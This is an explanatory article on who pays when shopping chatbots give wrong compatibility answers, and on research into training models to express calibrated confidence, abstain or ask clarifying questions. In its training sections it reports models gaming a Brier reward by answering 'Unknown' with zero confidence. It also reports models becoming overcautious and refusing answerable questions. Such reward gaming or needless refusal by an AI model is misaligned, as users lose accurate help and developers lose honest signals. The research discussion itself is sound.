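British traders can't contract out of the terms on fitness and description, but a warning can affect whether it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. "AI can make mistakes" probably wouldn't have much effect, but "We can't confirm fit without your serial number" might, because the shopper learns what information is missing. General warnings do little to change how people use a chatbot's advice, so a court that considered what the shopper understood might give them little weight.

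This gives shops a reason to have their chatbots hedge, but not necessarily in a useful way. A shop risks little by saying a part "may fit", because it promises almost nothing. If the chatbot says the part "fits if your serial number starts with 21", that creates a warranty, and the shop has to be right. A cautious lawyer would probably prefer the first answer, although the second would have prevented the damage to the floor.

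### When the chatbot belongs to somebody else

If the shopper had asked ChatGPT and then bought the pump from a shop that said nothing about model X, the sales rules would be little help, because they bind whoever sells the goods. OpenAI didn't sell the pump, and the shop didn't claim that it would fit. An online buyer in the EU or Britain can usually still cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, but often has to pay the return postage. Cancelling also doesn't cover the repairer's bill or the damage to the floor.

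A claim for negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, though not a sale of goods. In *Moffatt* the duty came from the airline's commercial relationship with its passenger. A paying subscriber also has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, but the chatbot answers questions on every subject and its terms warn about errors, so a court could reasonably hesitate to hold the company liable for every purchase based on its answers.

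Two German courts have held Google, a general AI provider, responsible to the subjects of its AI's false statements, but not to people who relied on them. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable because AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the court called the summaries Google's "own statements". The court rejected the defence that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. A court in Aachen later issued an interim injunction over false claims about a senior hospital doctor in Google's AI Mode, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*.

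These rulings make it harder for a provider to disown its chatbot's words. But they concerned false statements about the publishers and the doctor themselves, and the law has long protected people from false statements about them. Someone who buys the wrong pump has instead acted on a false statement about a pump. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case closer to the buyer's, in which a 60-year-old Dane is suing OpenAI after allegedly stopping his rent payments on ChatGPT's advice and losing his home.

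Marketplaces fall between the shop and the general chatbot. When Amazon's assistant, Rufus, tells a shopper that an independent seller's kit will fit, the seller hasn't made the statement and may not know about it. An American buyer would therefore have trouble calling it an affirmation "by the seller". The EU directive also takes into account public statements by those acting for the seller or earlier in the chain of sales, such as the manufacturer. But a marketplace isn't obviously either, and a private chat may not be a public statement. The buyer might have to bring a negligence claim against Amazon, which hardly anyone would do over one kit.

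### What changes on 9 December 2026

Product liability is a separate branch of law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless and never dealt with the victim. The EU has rewritten its rules in Directive 2024/2853. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

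The main change for chatbots in the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) is that software now counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. According to the directive's introduction, the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. The directive also covers free products that a company supplies commercially. A chatbot already on the market may lose its exemption, because a substantial update counts as a new product.

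The same introduction also says that "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. It doesn't say whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product or as information. One could argue that the answer is what the software does, so a chatbot that invents a safe dose is malfunctioning, just as a thermostat that overheats a house is. One could also argue that the answer is text, which harms people only when someone reads it and acts on it.

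A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive gives the second view some support. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot composes its answer for one person and can ask questions first, but a court that follows this ruling could well treat "yes, it fits" as information. Software that directly controlled an insulin pump would be a much clearer case of a product.

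If chatbot answers do count, the directive covers only some of the losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a consumer's property, such as the floor | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data, unless used for professional purposes | Yes |
| Property used only for work | No |
| Money wasted on a part that doesn't fit | No, if that is the only loss |

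The new rules have no minimum for property damage (Morais Leitão, *New rules on product liability*, 2024), while the old ones excluded damage worth less than €500. The shopper could therefore claim for a $70 rug as well as a $700 floor.

The claim would have to be against the chatbot's developer, because the pump isn't defective. Under the directive, a product is defective when it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, not when it is unfit for a buyer's purpose. This pump works properly in the other version of model X.

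Under the directive, a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer couldn't escape liability simply by displaying one. If it would be excessively difficult for a claimant to prove what went wrong inside an AI system, a court can presume that the product was defective once the claimant shows that this is likely. These provisions would matter most to someone injured by a wrong dose or a failed brake. For most people with a part that doesn't fit, the directive changes nothing, and they keep their existing rights against the seller.

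### What shops promise anyway

In practice, the shop's returns policy usually determines who pays, because few people will go to court over a $60 pump. Moffatt waited about 15 months from the first refund request to a decision, even in a tribunal designed to be quick and cheap.

eBay's "Guaranteed to fit" scheme offers free returns only to buyers who used its own fit check, not to someone who just asked a chatbot. A free return also doesn't pay a mechanic. If the pump shop had offered the same promise, the shopper would have recovered $60 of the $850, or about 7%.

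In the EU, a promise like this comes on top of the buyer's legal rights, and the seller has to say so in the guarantee. If a seller's advertising is more generous than the small print, the advertised terms normally apply. A shop that advertised "we pay if it doesn't fit" could have trouble limiting its payment to postage. The rule applies only to guarantees from sellers and producers, and a marketplace such as eBay is often neither.

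On a marketplace, a free return can also move the loss to a business that had no part in the mistake. The Amazon seller whose kits came back after Rufus gave wrong answers complained about this.

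## Can training make a model say how sure it is?

The law can make the shop pay for a wrong "yes" instead of the driver, but the driver still has pads that don't fit. It would help more if the chatbot had expressed doubt. Small models, at least, often contain a signal of doubt that doesn't show in their wording, and researchers have tried several ways of training them to express it.

### Learning from labelled answers

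A developer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In this case, each example contains a question, an answer and a confidence figure. The developer sets the figure by asking the model the question many times and counting how often it answers correctly.

Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B, the small model that gave close to maximum confidence for nearly all its answers. Cacioli published the method and the rules for judging the experiment in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the confidence label for each question ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were.

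The plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. That left 1,107 examples, of which 963 had a confidence label of 95%. With so few low labels, the model kept reporting high confidence for everything. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the preregistered conditions for stopping.

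Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which wasn't part of the plan. This time the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence labels scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the labels and not just from practice with the format.

The rescued model almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%. About 77% of its "95%" answers were right, compared with 22% of its "5%" answers. A user could therefore tell which answers were more reliable, but the percentages themselves would be misleading. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. The first version, which wasn't trained on the 893 questions, lost as much, so the wrong answers among them probably weren't the main cause.

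Cacioli describes the result as compressing ten answers' worth of information into one, and compares its AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten-answer count. But that count uses an answer key to see how many of the ten were right, and a chatbot wouldn't have one for a new question. The result was also unplanned and comes from one small model and a single training run, so it needs repeating.

*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a penalty based on the Brier score, so the developer doesn't need confidence labels and only has to know whether each answer was right.

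### Why a Brier reward favours honesty

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a probability q. The squared error is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term, p(1 − p), by stating a different q. The other term, (q − p)², is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The expected squared error is therefore lowest when the model states the true probability.

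Developers can build this into reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward for a reasoning model is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error from this reward. The expected reward is then:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

If a chatbot tells Tourer owners that the pads for 300 mm rotors fit, and they fit 80% of the cars, the two rewards compare like this:

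| Stated confidence | Average reward for correctness alone | Average reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.6175 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

If the reward depends only on correctness, the chatbot gets 0.80 whatever confidence it states. The reward therefore won't counteract anything else in its training that favours a confident tone.

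The combined reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. When the model's stated confidence matches its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², which rises with p. Without the reward for correctness, the expected reward is at most −p(1 − p). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns at most −0.16 on average, so the model would score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

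Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model on the Brier term alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. Models that exploited a reward this way sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A bad choice of weights can have the same effect. If the developer doubles the Brier term, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model scores better by giving up on hard questions. On one set of reading questions, doubling the term reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On one set of maths problems, the model gave up on nearly everything, including easy problems, about half of which it could otherwise solve. On another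 maths set, doubling the term made almost no difference.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the models' errors mostly shifted in the expected direction. A developer might well prefer to penalise overconfidence more in a chatbot that answers questions about doses.

### Results with the Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For a third of the questions, the paragraphs contained all the necessary information. For the rest, the researchers had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, much as a Tourer owner's question might not mention the towing package. The model learned to write out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence figure.

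| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The middle row is what one would expect from a model that says "100%" every time. The model was right 63% of the time, a gap of 37 points between its confidence and its accuracy, and its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the questions in this test came with both relevant paragraphs, so the test doesn't show how well the model handles questions when the deciding fact is missing.

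Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Telling the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

A weakness of this approach is that reinforcement learning adjusts only the responses a model produces during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before this training. If a model hardly ever states a confidence of 30%, training has few chances to reward it for doing so when 30% is accurate. They also proved that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion to how rarely the model uses that value.

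After training with the Brier reward, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters still gave mostly the same few high confidence figures. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning, in four steps:

1. The model answers each question 50 times.
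2. Each answer gets a confidence label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the success rate is 60%, right answers get the label 80% and wrong ones 30%.
3. The researchers pick equal numbers of examples for each label, which avoids the shortage of low labels that spoiled Cacioli's first attempt.
4. The model learns the confidence figures from all the examples, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

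With the Brier reward, this preparation lowered ECE on maths tests from 0.145 to 0.086. Four other reinforcement learning methods also improved, and accuracy rose slightly on average. But when Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a maths model on 500 written analyses before reinforcement learning, its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward in another way, by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

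### Training against a reader

A percentage is easy to score, but a chatbot usually answers a driver with a paragraph. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore scored the predictions a reader can make from the text. They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages.

In the first stage, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarised them. If a claim appeared in 90% of the paragraphs, the summary included it with about 90% confidence, expressed sometimes as a number and sometimes in words. Llama then learned to write paragraphs like the summaries.

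In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph without seeing the question that the paragraph would help answer. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Suppose the paragraph is about the Tourer's brakes and the question is which rotors a particular car has. 80% of Tourers have 300 mm rotors and 20% have 320 mm. If the paragraph leads the reader to assign those same probabilities, the average reward across all Tourers is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. If it makes the reader 95% sure of 300 mm, the average falls to −0.64.

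Llama couldn't raise this reward by being wrong on purpose, because the reward depends on how much probability the reader gives the right answer. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated predictions from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies to people who rely entirely on the chatbot.

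Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, modelled a simpler decision, whether a listener accepts the answer. Mistral 7B answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model acted as the listener. It saw each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to judge by how the reply sounded. The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes:

| Answer | Listener's decision | Rank |
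|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Joint best |
| Wrong | Rejects | Joint best |
| Right | Rejects | Third |
| Wrong | Accepts | Worst |

Researchers trained Mistral to favour the higher-ranked reply in each of about 14,000 pairs. The training covers more than explicit hedges, because details and an authoritative tone can also persuade the listener.

Five people judged just under 80 answers from the model before training and just under 80 from after, without knowing the right ones. They accepted 32 wrong answers before training and 17 after, while the number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. This is a better result than most hedging experiments have produced, but it comes from very few people. The training also made some confident replies rude. The model added "Duh" when it answered, with a claimed confidence of 100%, that the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor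 was December.

Much of the later work trains models to express confidence as numbers instead of in words. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to add a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. If the scores are accurate, a driver could see that the chatbot's confidence is high for the brand of the brake pads but low for the rotor size.

### Training to abstain

A model can also learn to withhold an answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used a scoring rule based on a required confidence τ (tau), much like the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above τ.

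The researchers compared two ways of using the rule with Qwen3-14B. In the first, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, in four variants. In the second, they left its answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to predict which were right. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions, and the system showed an answer only if the selector's estimate was above τ.

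These are the results per 100 questions, averaged over required confidences of 65% and 85%. The second set consists of questions people typed into Google, and neither the model nor the selector trained on them.

| Method | Trivia, right | Trivia, wrong | Google questions, right | Google questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the required confidence | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
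| Filter based on the untrained model's confidence | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Trained selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

On trivia, the selector was clearly better than the filter, with more right answers and about as many wrong ones. On the Google questions, it still scored below zero, so never answering would have been better. The automatic marking was too strict, because it rejected right answers in an unexpected form, but correcting a sample of the marks didn't change either conclusion.

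The reinforcement learning results were inconclusive because the differences between the variants changed direction from one training run to the next. The researchers point out that the method learns by comparing several responses to the same question. If none of the responses abstains, a higher τ lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the comparison, so the model can learn when to abstain only if it sometimes tries abstaining.

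A shop might want its chatbot to be 95% sure about brake pads but only 70% sure about floor mats. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to follow targets like these when they are given in the prompt. It notes that the model in an earlier attempt by other researchers didn't learn to behave differently for different targets.

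### When a model becomes too cautious

A model that refuses everything never gives a wrong answer, so a low error rate alone can't show that training worked. Researchers also have to measure what users lose when the model refuses to answer.

Terven and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. On trivia, coverage was 30.9% for the selector and 79.4% for the untrained model. Per 100 questions, the selector gave about 30 fewer wrong answers and about 19 fewer right ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong part wastes a day's work, but not if the customer can return it at the counter.

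When some questions have no answer, researchers can measure what share of those questions a model refuses and what share of its refusals are warranted. *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, reports these as abstention recall and abstention precision. If 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model refuses 40, including all 20, its recall is 100% but its precision is only 50%, because half of its refusals were unnecessary. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single figure, the share of responses in which the model either answers correctly or avoids giving a wrong answer.

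LACIE shows why such measures are necessary. After training, Mistral abstained on 25.3% of trivia questions, up from 0.8%, although none of the training examples was an abstention. Most of these were questions that the original model was likely to get wrong, but the trained model also abstained on some that the original had answered correctly. For example, when asked which number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", but the trained model wrote that it wasn't familiar with her work.

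The simulated listener accepted 76% of the right answers before training and 55% afterwards, counting abstentions as losses. The five people didn't show this drop. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues encouraged caution by ranking a wrong answer that the listener accepts below a right one that it rejects. A developer who cares more about missed sales than returned parts could reverse that order.

Some papers report little or no loss of accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to refuse unanswerable questions and then explain what was wrong with them. The trained model was more accurate than the original on answerable questions, and its refusals and explanations improved together during training.

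### New subjects, longer answers and ordinary prose

Training usually improves a model's stated confidence on subjects it hasn't practised, but the results are still worse than on familiar ones. Lower figures are better in every row of this table except Cacioli's.

| Method and measure | Familiar questions, before → after | New questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, ECE | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
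| Wang and colleagues, ECE | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |
| Cacioli's unplanned version, AUROC | 0.55 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.62 |
| Terven and colleagues' selector, share of shown answers that were wrong | 23% → 14.5% | 64% → 43% |

(For Terven and colleagues, "before" is the filter based on the untrained model's confidence.)

An ECE of about 0.2 on new subjects is an improvement, but it is still worse than the 0.15 of the chatbot that told every Tourer owner "95%". In Damani and colleagues' test, rewarding correctness alone raised the ECE on new subjects from 0.40 to 0.46. Calibration learned on trivia may therefore not hold for brake parts.

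LACIE's training on trivia also carried over to questions about common misconceptions. Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The best evidence on longer answers comes from Band and colleagues. They trained a model only on trivia topics, but simulated readers who used its paragraphs also made better calibrated predictions about school science and biomedical questions. When the model wrote biographies of 500 people, the confidence it stated for individual claims was reasonably accurate. A larger share of its claims were also true than in biographies from the model trained to be factual, partly because the calibrated model made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

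A well-hedged paragraph can still mislead. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who believed it was one of those two would have ruled out the correct country.

These biographies are also the best test of whether a model expresses uncertainty unprompted, because the request was only to write a paragraph about the person. Most of the other methods require a confidence figure in a fixed format, and even in LACIE the model was told to express its confidence. A model trained to give accurate percentages may not also write "probably" in an ordinary reply. When Liu, Yona and colleagues tried three existing methods for matching confidence to accuracy, two made the models' wording less faithful.

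A model can also be trained to state its confidence in words, but this seems to work less well than percentages. When Wang and colleagues had a model rate its answers "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC on the maths tests was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for percentages. This may be because three words can't express many degrees of doubt.

The experiments described in detail here mostly used questions about trivia, maths, reading and general science. The biomedical questions were the closest to medicine, and none of the experiments used parts, product specifications or doses. Companies that run shop or medical chatbots may have tried such training without publishing the results.

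A developer could turn the entries in a parts catalogue into questions with known answers, leave the rotor size out of some, and score the model's answers and confidence as Damani and colleagues did. At best, a model trained this way would learn to tell Tourer owners that the 300 mm pads have an 80% chance of fitting. It wouldn't learn to ask whether the car has the towing package, because the reward covers only the answer and its percentage. *Abstain-R1* comes closer to what the driver needs, since it also rewards the model for explaining why it can't answer.

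## What does a careful and still useful answer look like?

In early 2024, a reporter for the technology news site GeekWire tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, before most customers had access to it. The reporter was looking for a trainer, a stand that turns an ordinary bike into an exercise bike, but knew only that the bike was a Raleigh Cadent 2. Rufus said to look for a trainer that takes 700c wheels and quick-release axles, and suggested several. The reporter confirmed the wheel size and called this one of the high points of the test.

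Rufus did worst later in the same chat, when the reporter asked about some other trainers. It said it did "not have enough information about your specific bike" to say whether all of them were compatible. The reporter repeated the make and model, but Rufus still asked for the bike's specifications.

Perhaps Rufus couldn't settle the question for those trainers, in which case it was right not to say yes. But the reply left the reporter with nothing to do next. It didn't name the specifications that mattered, although Rufus had supplied two of them earlier in the chat, and it didn't explain how to find them. Something like this would have been just as cautious and much more useful:

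> These should work if their listings mention 700c wheels and quick-release axles, which I believe your Cadent 2 has. You can check by looking for "700" on the side of the tyre and a small lever at the end of the rear axle.

### Rewriting "yes" and "consult a professional"

A good answer to a compatibility question has up to five parts. For the brake pads that fit Tourers with 300 mm rotors, they are:

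| Part of the answer | For the 2019 Tourer |
|---|---|
| The likeliest verdict | The pads probably fit |
| What the chatbot checked | Corran's catalogue, by make, model and year |
| The condition | The car has 300 mm front rotors |
| What would settle it | The VIN, or the width of the rotor |
| What to do if the condition fails | Order CB-40718 instead |

The flat answer "Yes, these pads will fit your Tourer" then becomes:

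> These pads will probably fit. Corran's catalogue lists them for 2019 Tourers with 300 mm front rotors, which most 2019 Tourers have. Cars with the towing package have 320 mm rotors and need CB-40718. To see which you have, you can enter your VIN on Corran's parts site, or take a wheel off and measure across the rotor.

The chatbot should give a part number only if it has consulted the catalogue. If it is working from memory, it should say so and leave out the number, which it may have made up.

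The opposite failure is a reply such as "Brake compatibility depends on many factors. Please consult a qualified professional." This is true of every car and every brake pad, so the driver learns nothing from it. Sending someone to a professional is often good advice, especially if they have never changed brake pads, but the chatbot can make the visit shorter:

> I can't tell from the make, model and year, because Corran used two sizes of front rotor in 2019. A Corran dealer's parts desk can tell you which front pads the car takes if you give them your VIN. If the new pads aren't the same shape as the old ones, you shouldn't fit them.

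For medicines, the equivalent is telling a patient to ask a pharmacist about two named drugs and to have a full list of their medicines and doses ready.

Not every answer needs all five parts. If the driver has given the VIN and the chatbot has looked it up, "Yes, Corran lists these pads for your VIN" is enough. Extra caveats would do some harm, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment did worse when a right answer came with a hedge. Extra explanation can also do harm, because it tends to make readers more confident without helping them spot errors.

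### When is "probably" good enough?

A driver who reads "probably" still has to decide whether to order. Suppose a right purchase is worth b to the buyer, after paying for it, and a wrong one costs c in postage, time and damage. If the part has a probability p of fitting, ordering it is worth on average:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Not ordering is worth zero, so the buyer should order if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c. This rearranges to:

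p > c ÷ (b + c)

An air filter from a shop with free returns might be worth $20 to the driver if it fits and cost $5 in wasted time if it doesn't. Buying it is worthwhile if the chance that it fits is above 5 ÷ (20 + 5), or 20%, so "probably fits" is enough for the driver to decide.

Suppose a nurse wants to run two drugs through the same intravenous line. Sharing saves setting up a second line, but if the drugs are incompatible, a blocked line or particles in the patient's blood might be 1,000 times as bad as that extra work. The threshold for sharing the line is then a 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9%, chance that the drugs are compatible. If the harm were only 100 times as bad, the threshold would still be about 99%.

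Often the buyer can also check first. If a check costs k and settles the question, the buyer orders only if the part fits, so checking is worth p × b − k on average. That is better than ordering straight away if k is less than (1 − p) × c. Here are three decisions at the same 80% confidence, with invented costs:

| Decision | b | c | Threshold | Cost of checking | Value of acting now | Value of checking first |
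|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the filter | $20 | $5 | 20% | $3 | $15 | $13 |
| Order the brake pads | $40 | $60 | 60% | $10 | $20 | $22 |
| Mix the drugs | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 | −199.2 | 0.7 |

(For the drugs, the unit is the trouble of setting up a second line.)

The driver should order the filter, but measure the rotors before ordering the pads. The nurse should keep the drugs apart until someone finds a record that they are compatible. A chatbot doesn't know exactly how bad each mistake would be, but it can usually tell that a wrong filter is a nuisance and a wrong drug mixture could injure someone.

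The probability also has to be reliable. For the filter, a rough guess is enough, because the advice is the same at 40% as at 90%. For the drugs, somebody would have to show that the answers the chatbot gives with 99.9% confidence are wrong no more than once in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 such answers without an error, since a chatbot with an error rate of one in 1,000 would get that many right in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The test of GPT-5 on surgical patients' drugs had 80 replies, and four failed. For a mixture like this, a chatbot's own confidence can't justify going ahead, so its answer should rest on a record.

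### Should the chatbot ask first?

Often the cheapest check is to ask the user a question. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, studied when people do this with each other. They started from expected regret, the average amount that someone loses by acting now instead of with full information. For the driver about to order the pads, it is (1 − p) × c, or $12. In their model, the chance that someone asks a question rises with expected regret:

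P(ask) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−τ × (expected regret − t)))

When expected regret equals t, the person is as likely to ask as to act. The other constant, τ, sets how sharply the chance of asking rises around that point.

In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as "What drinks do you have?" Each person knew roughly what the customer wanted in some situations but not in others. Not knowing made people more likely to list every drink if there were only a few, and more likely to ask a question if there were many. This seems a good rule for parts too. The Tourer has two rotor sizes, so a chatbot can name the right pads for each and let the driver choose. If a washing machine's model number covers dozens of versions, the chatbot should ask for the serial number.

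In the second experiment, 118 people imagined situations where a request was unclear, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets, and rated how likely they would be to ask a question or act. Having two possible meanings instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third meaning added nothing. Making the consequences of a mistake worse added only about 4.5 points, so a chatbot that imitated these people might not ask enough about doses.

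The user also has to be able to answer the chatbot's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions about software tasks, notes that "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but provides little guidance, while a very technical question may ask for something the user can't know. Many Tourer owners couldn't answer "Which brake configuration do you have?" "Does your car have the towing package?" is better, though an owner who bought the car used might not know. The chatbot could instead ask for the VIN, which is on the registration papers.

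Every question a chatbot asks takes up some of the user's time. *LHAW* (2026) tested how an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, responds when told that the user is waiting to help, available while doing other work, or very busy. The busier Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the user was, the more each question improved the result, presumably because the model dropped its least useful questions.

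A less obvious drawback of asking questions is that they change how people read the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of requirements for each. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might ask whether the buyer wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that suited this preference but took two weeks to arrive, when the buyer needed it within one.

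| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. They were more likely to accept a wrong reply if the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%, compared with 43% for errors elsewhere). Similarly, if a chatbot asks a driver whether quiet or long-lasting pads matter more, the driver may assume it has considered the brakes as a whole, even though it never asked about the rotors.

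Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors in advance, so their experiment couldn't show the main benefit of asking, which is a more accurate answer. Judging by their acceptance rates, if asking raises the share of wrong replies that people accept from 39% to 52%, the questions must remove more than a quarter of the chatbot's errors before people accept fewer wrong replies overall (0.75 × 52% = 39%). Asking about the towing package could easily do that, but asking about noise wouldn't. Repeating the deciding fact in the reply would probably also help, as in "You said your car doesn't have the towing package, so it should have 300 mm rotors", because it gives the driver another chance to correct it.

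### Looking up the answer

Some systems reduce the guessing by consulting a source for every answer. iFixit says that its repair assistant, FixBot, first identifies the exact model of the device, if necessary from a photo of its label. It then searches about 125,000 repair guides, a forum and a large collection of manuals, and can check part numbers against the model. The exact model matters because it can determine which part to replace. For example, someone with an iPad 2 can replace just the cracked glass for about $25, while on newer iPads the glass and display are a single part.

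iFixit also says it tests FixBot on thousands of real repair questions, but its announcement gives no scores, and FixBot's mistakes in The Verge's trial show that access to manuals doesn't guarantee a right answer. If iFixit has no guide for a machine, such as a 2003 Kenmore dryer, FixBot uses makers' documents, web searches and information about similar models. That may be good enough for explaining a repair, but it is a risky way to choose a part, because similar models often take different ones. The answer should at least say which model the information came from.

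The announcement also includes a story about iFixit's founder, who made six trips to buy wheel bearings for a boat trailer before discovering that the axle used two sizes. iFixit presents this as the kind of problem FixBot would solve. A chatbot might have saved several trips by asking for the number on each bearing. If it had read only one number and assumed the other bearing matched, it would have caused another trip.

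For electronics, Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *DRCY*, describe a system that the company AllSpice built to review circuit boards before a factory makes them. An error that gets through can cost tens of thousands of dollars to fix. The system, DRCY, works roughly like this:

1. It sorts the components into groups that work together, such as a voltage regulator and the parts around it, and reads their part numbers.
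2. It looks for each component's datasheet in a distributor's database or the customer's own files, then extracts the functions of the pins, the electrical limits and the recommended circuits.
3. A model scores the extraction out of 10. If the score is too low, DRCY tries another source, up to five attempts in all, and keeps the best result.
4. Several copies of a model review each group separately. Another model combines their findings, trusting an error more if several copies found it.
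5. DRCY posts its comments on the design, with a link to the datasheet it used.

The link is probably the most useful part for an engineer, who can open the datasheet and check the reasoning. The score is a weaker safeguard. Pin functions count for 40% of it, so an extraction that missed all of them could still get 6 out of 10. The score also measures only how complete the extraction is, so it can't show whether the datasheet is for the right version of the component. If the datasheet is for the wrong version, all the copies may agree on the same wrong answer.

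Dumont and colleagues report no accuracy figures for DRCY, though they say several large companies use it. Better evidence for this approach comes from DEVICES, which got 97.5% of its datasheet checks right, but on only seven designs.

*SafeRx* brings together medicine records from several countries, including 9,088 on whether two drugs can share an intravenous line. The sources use different names for drugs, so the software has to match names that mean the same substance. Three of the developers checked 200 of its 2,190 names and found that 18 were misspelt or nonstandard, such as "metadone" for methadone. They corrected those, but if the unchecked names have errors at the same rate, about 180 more need correcting.

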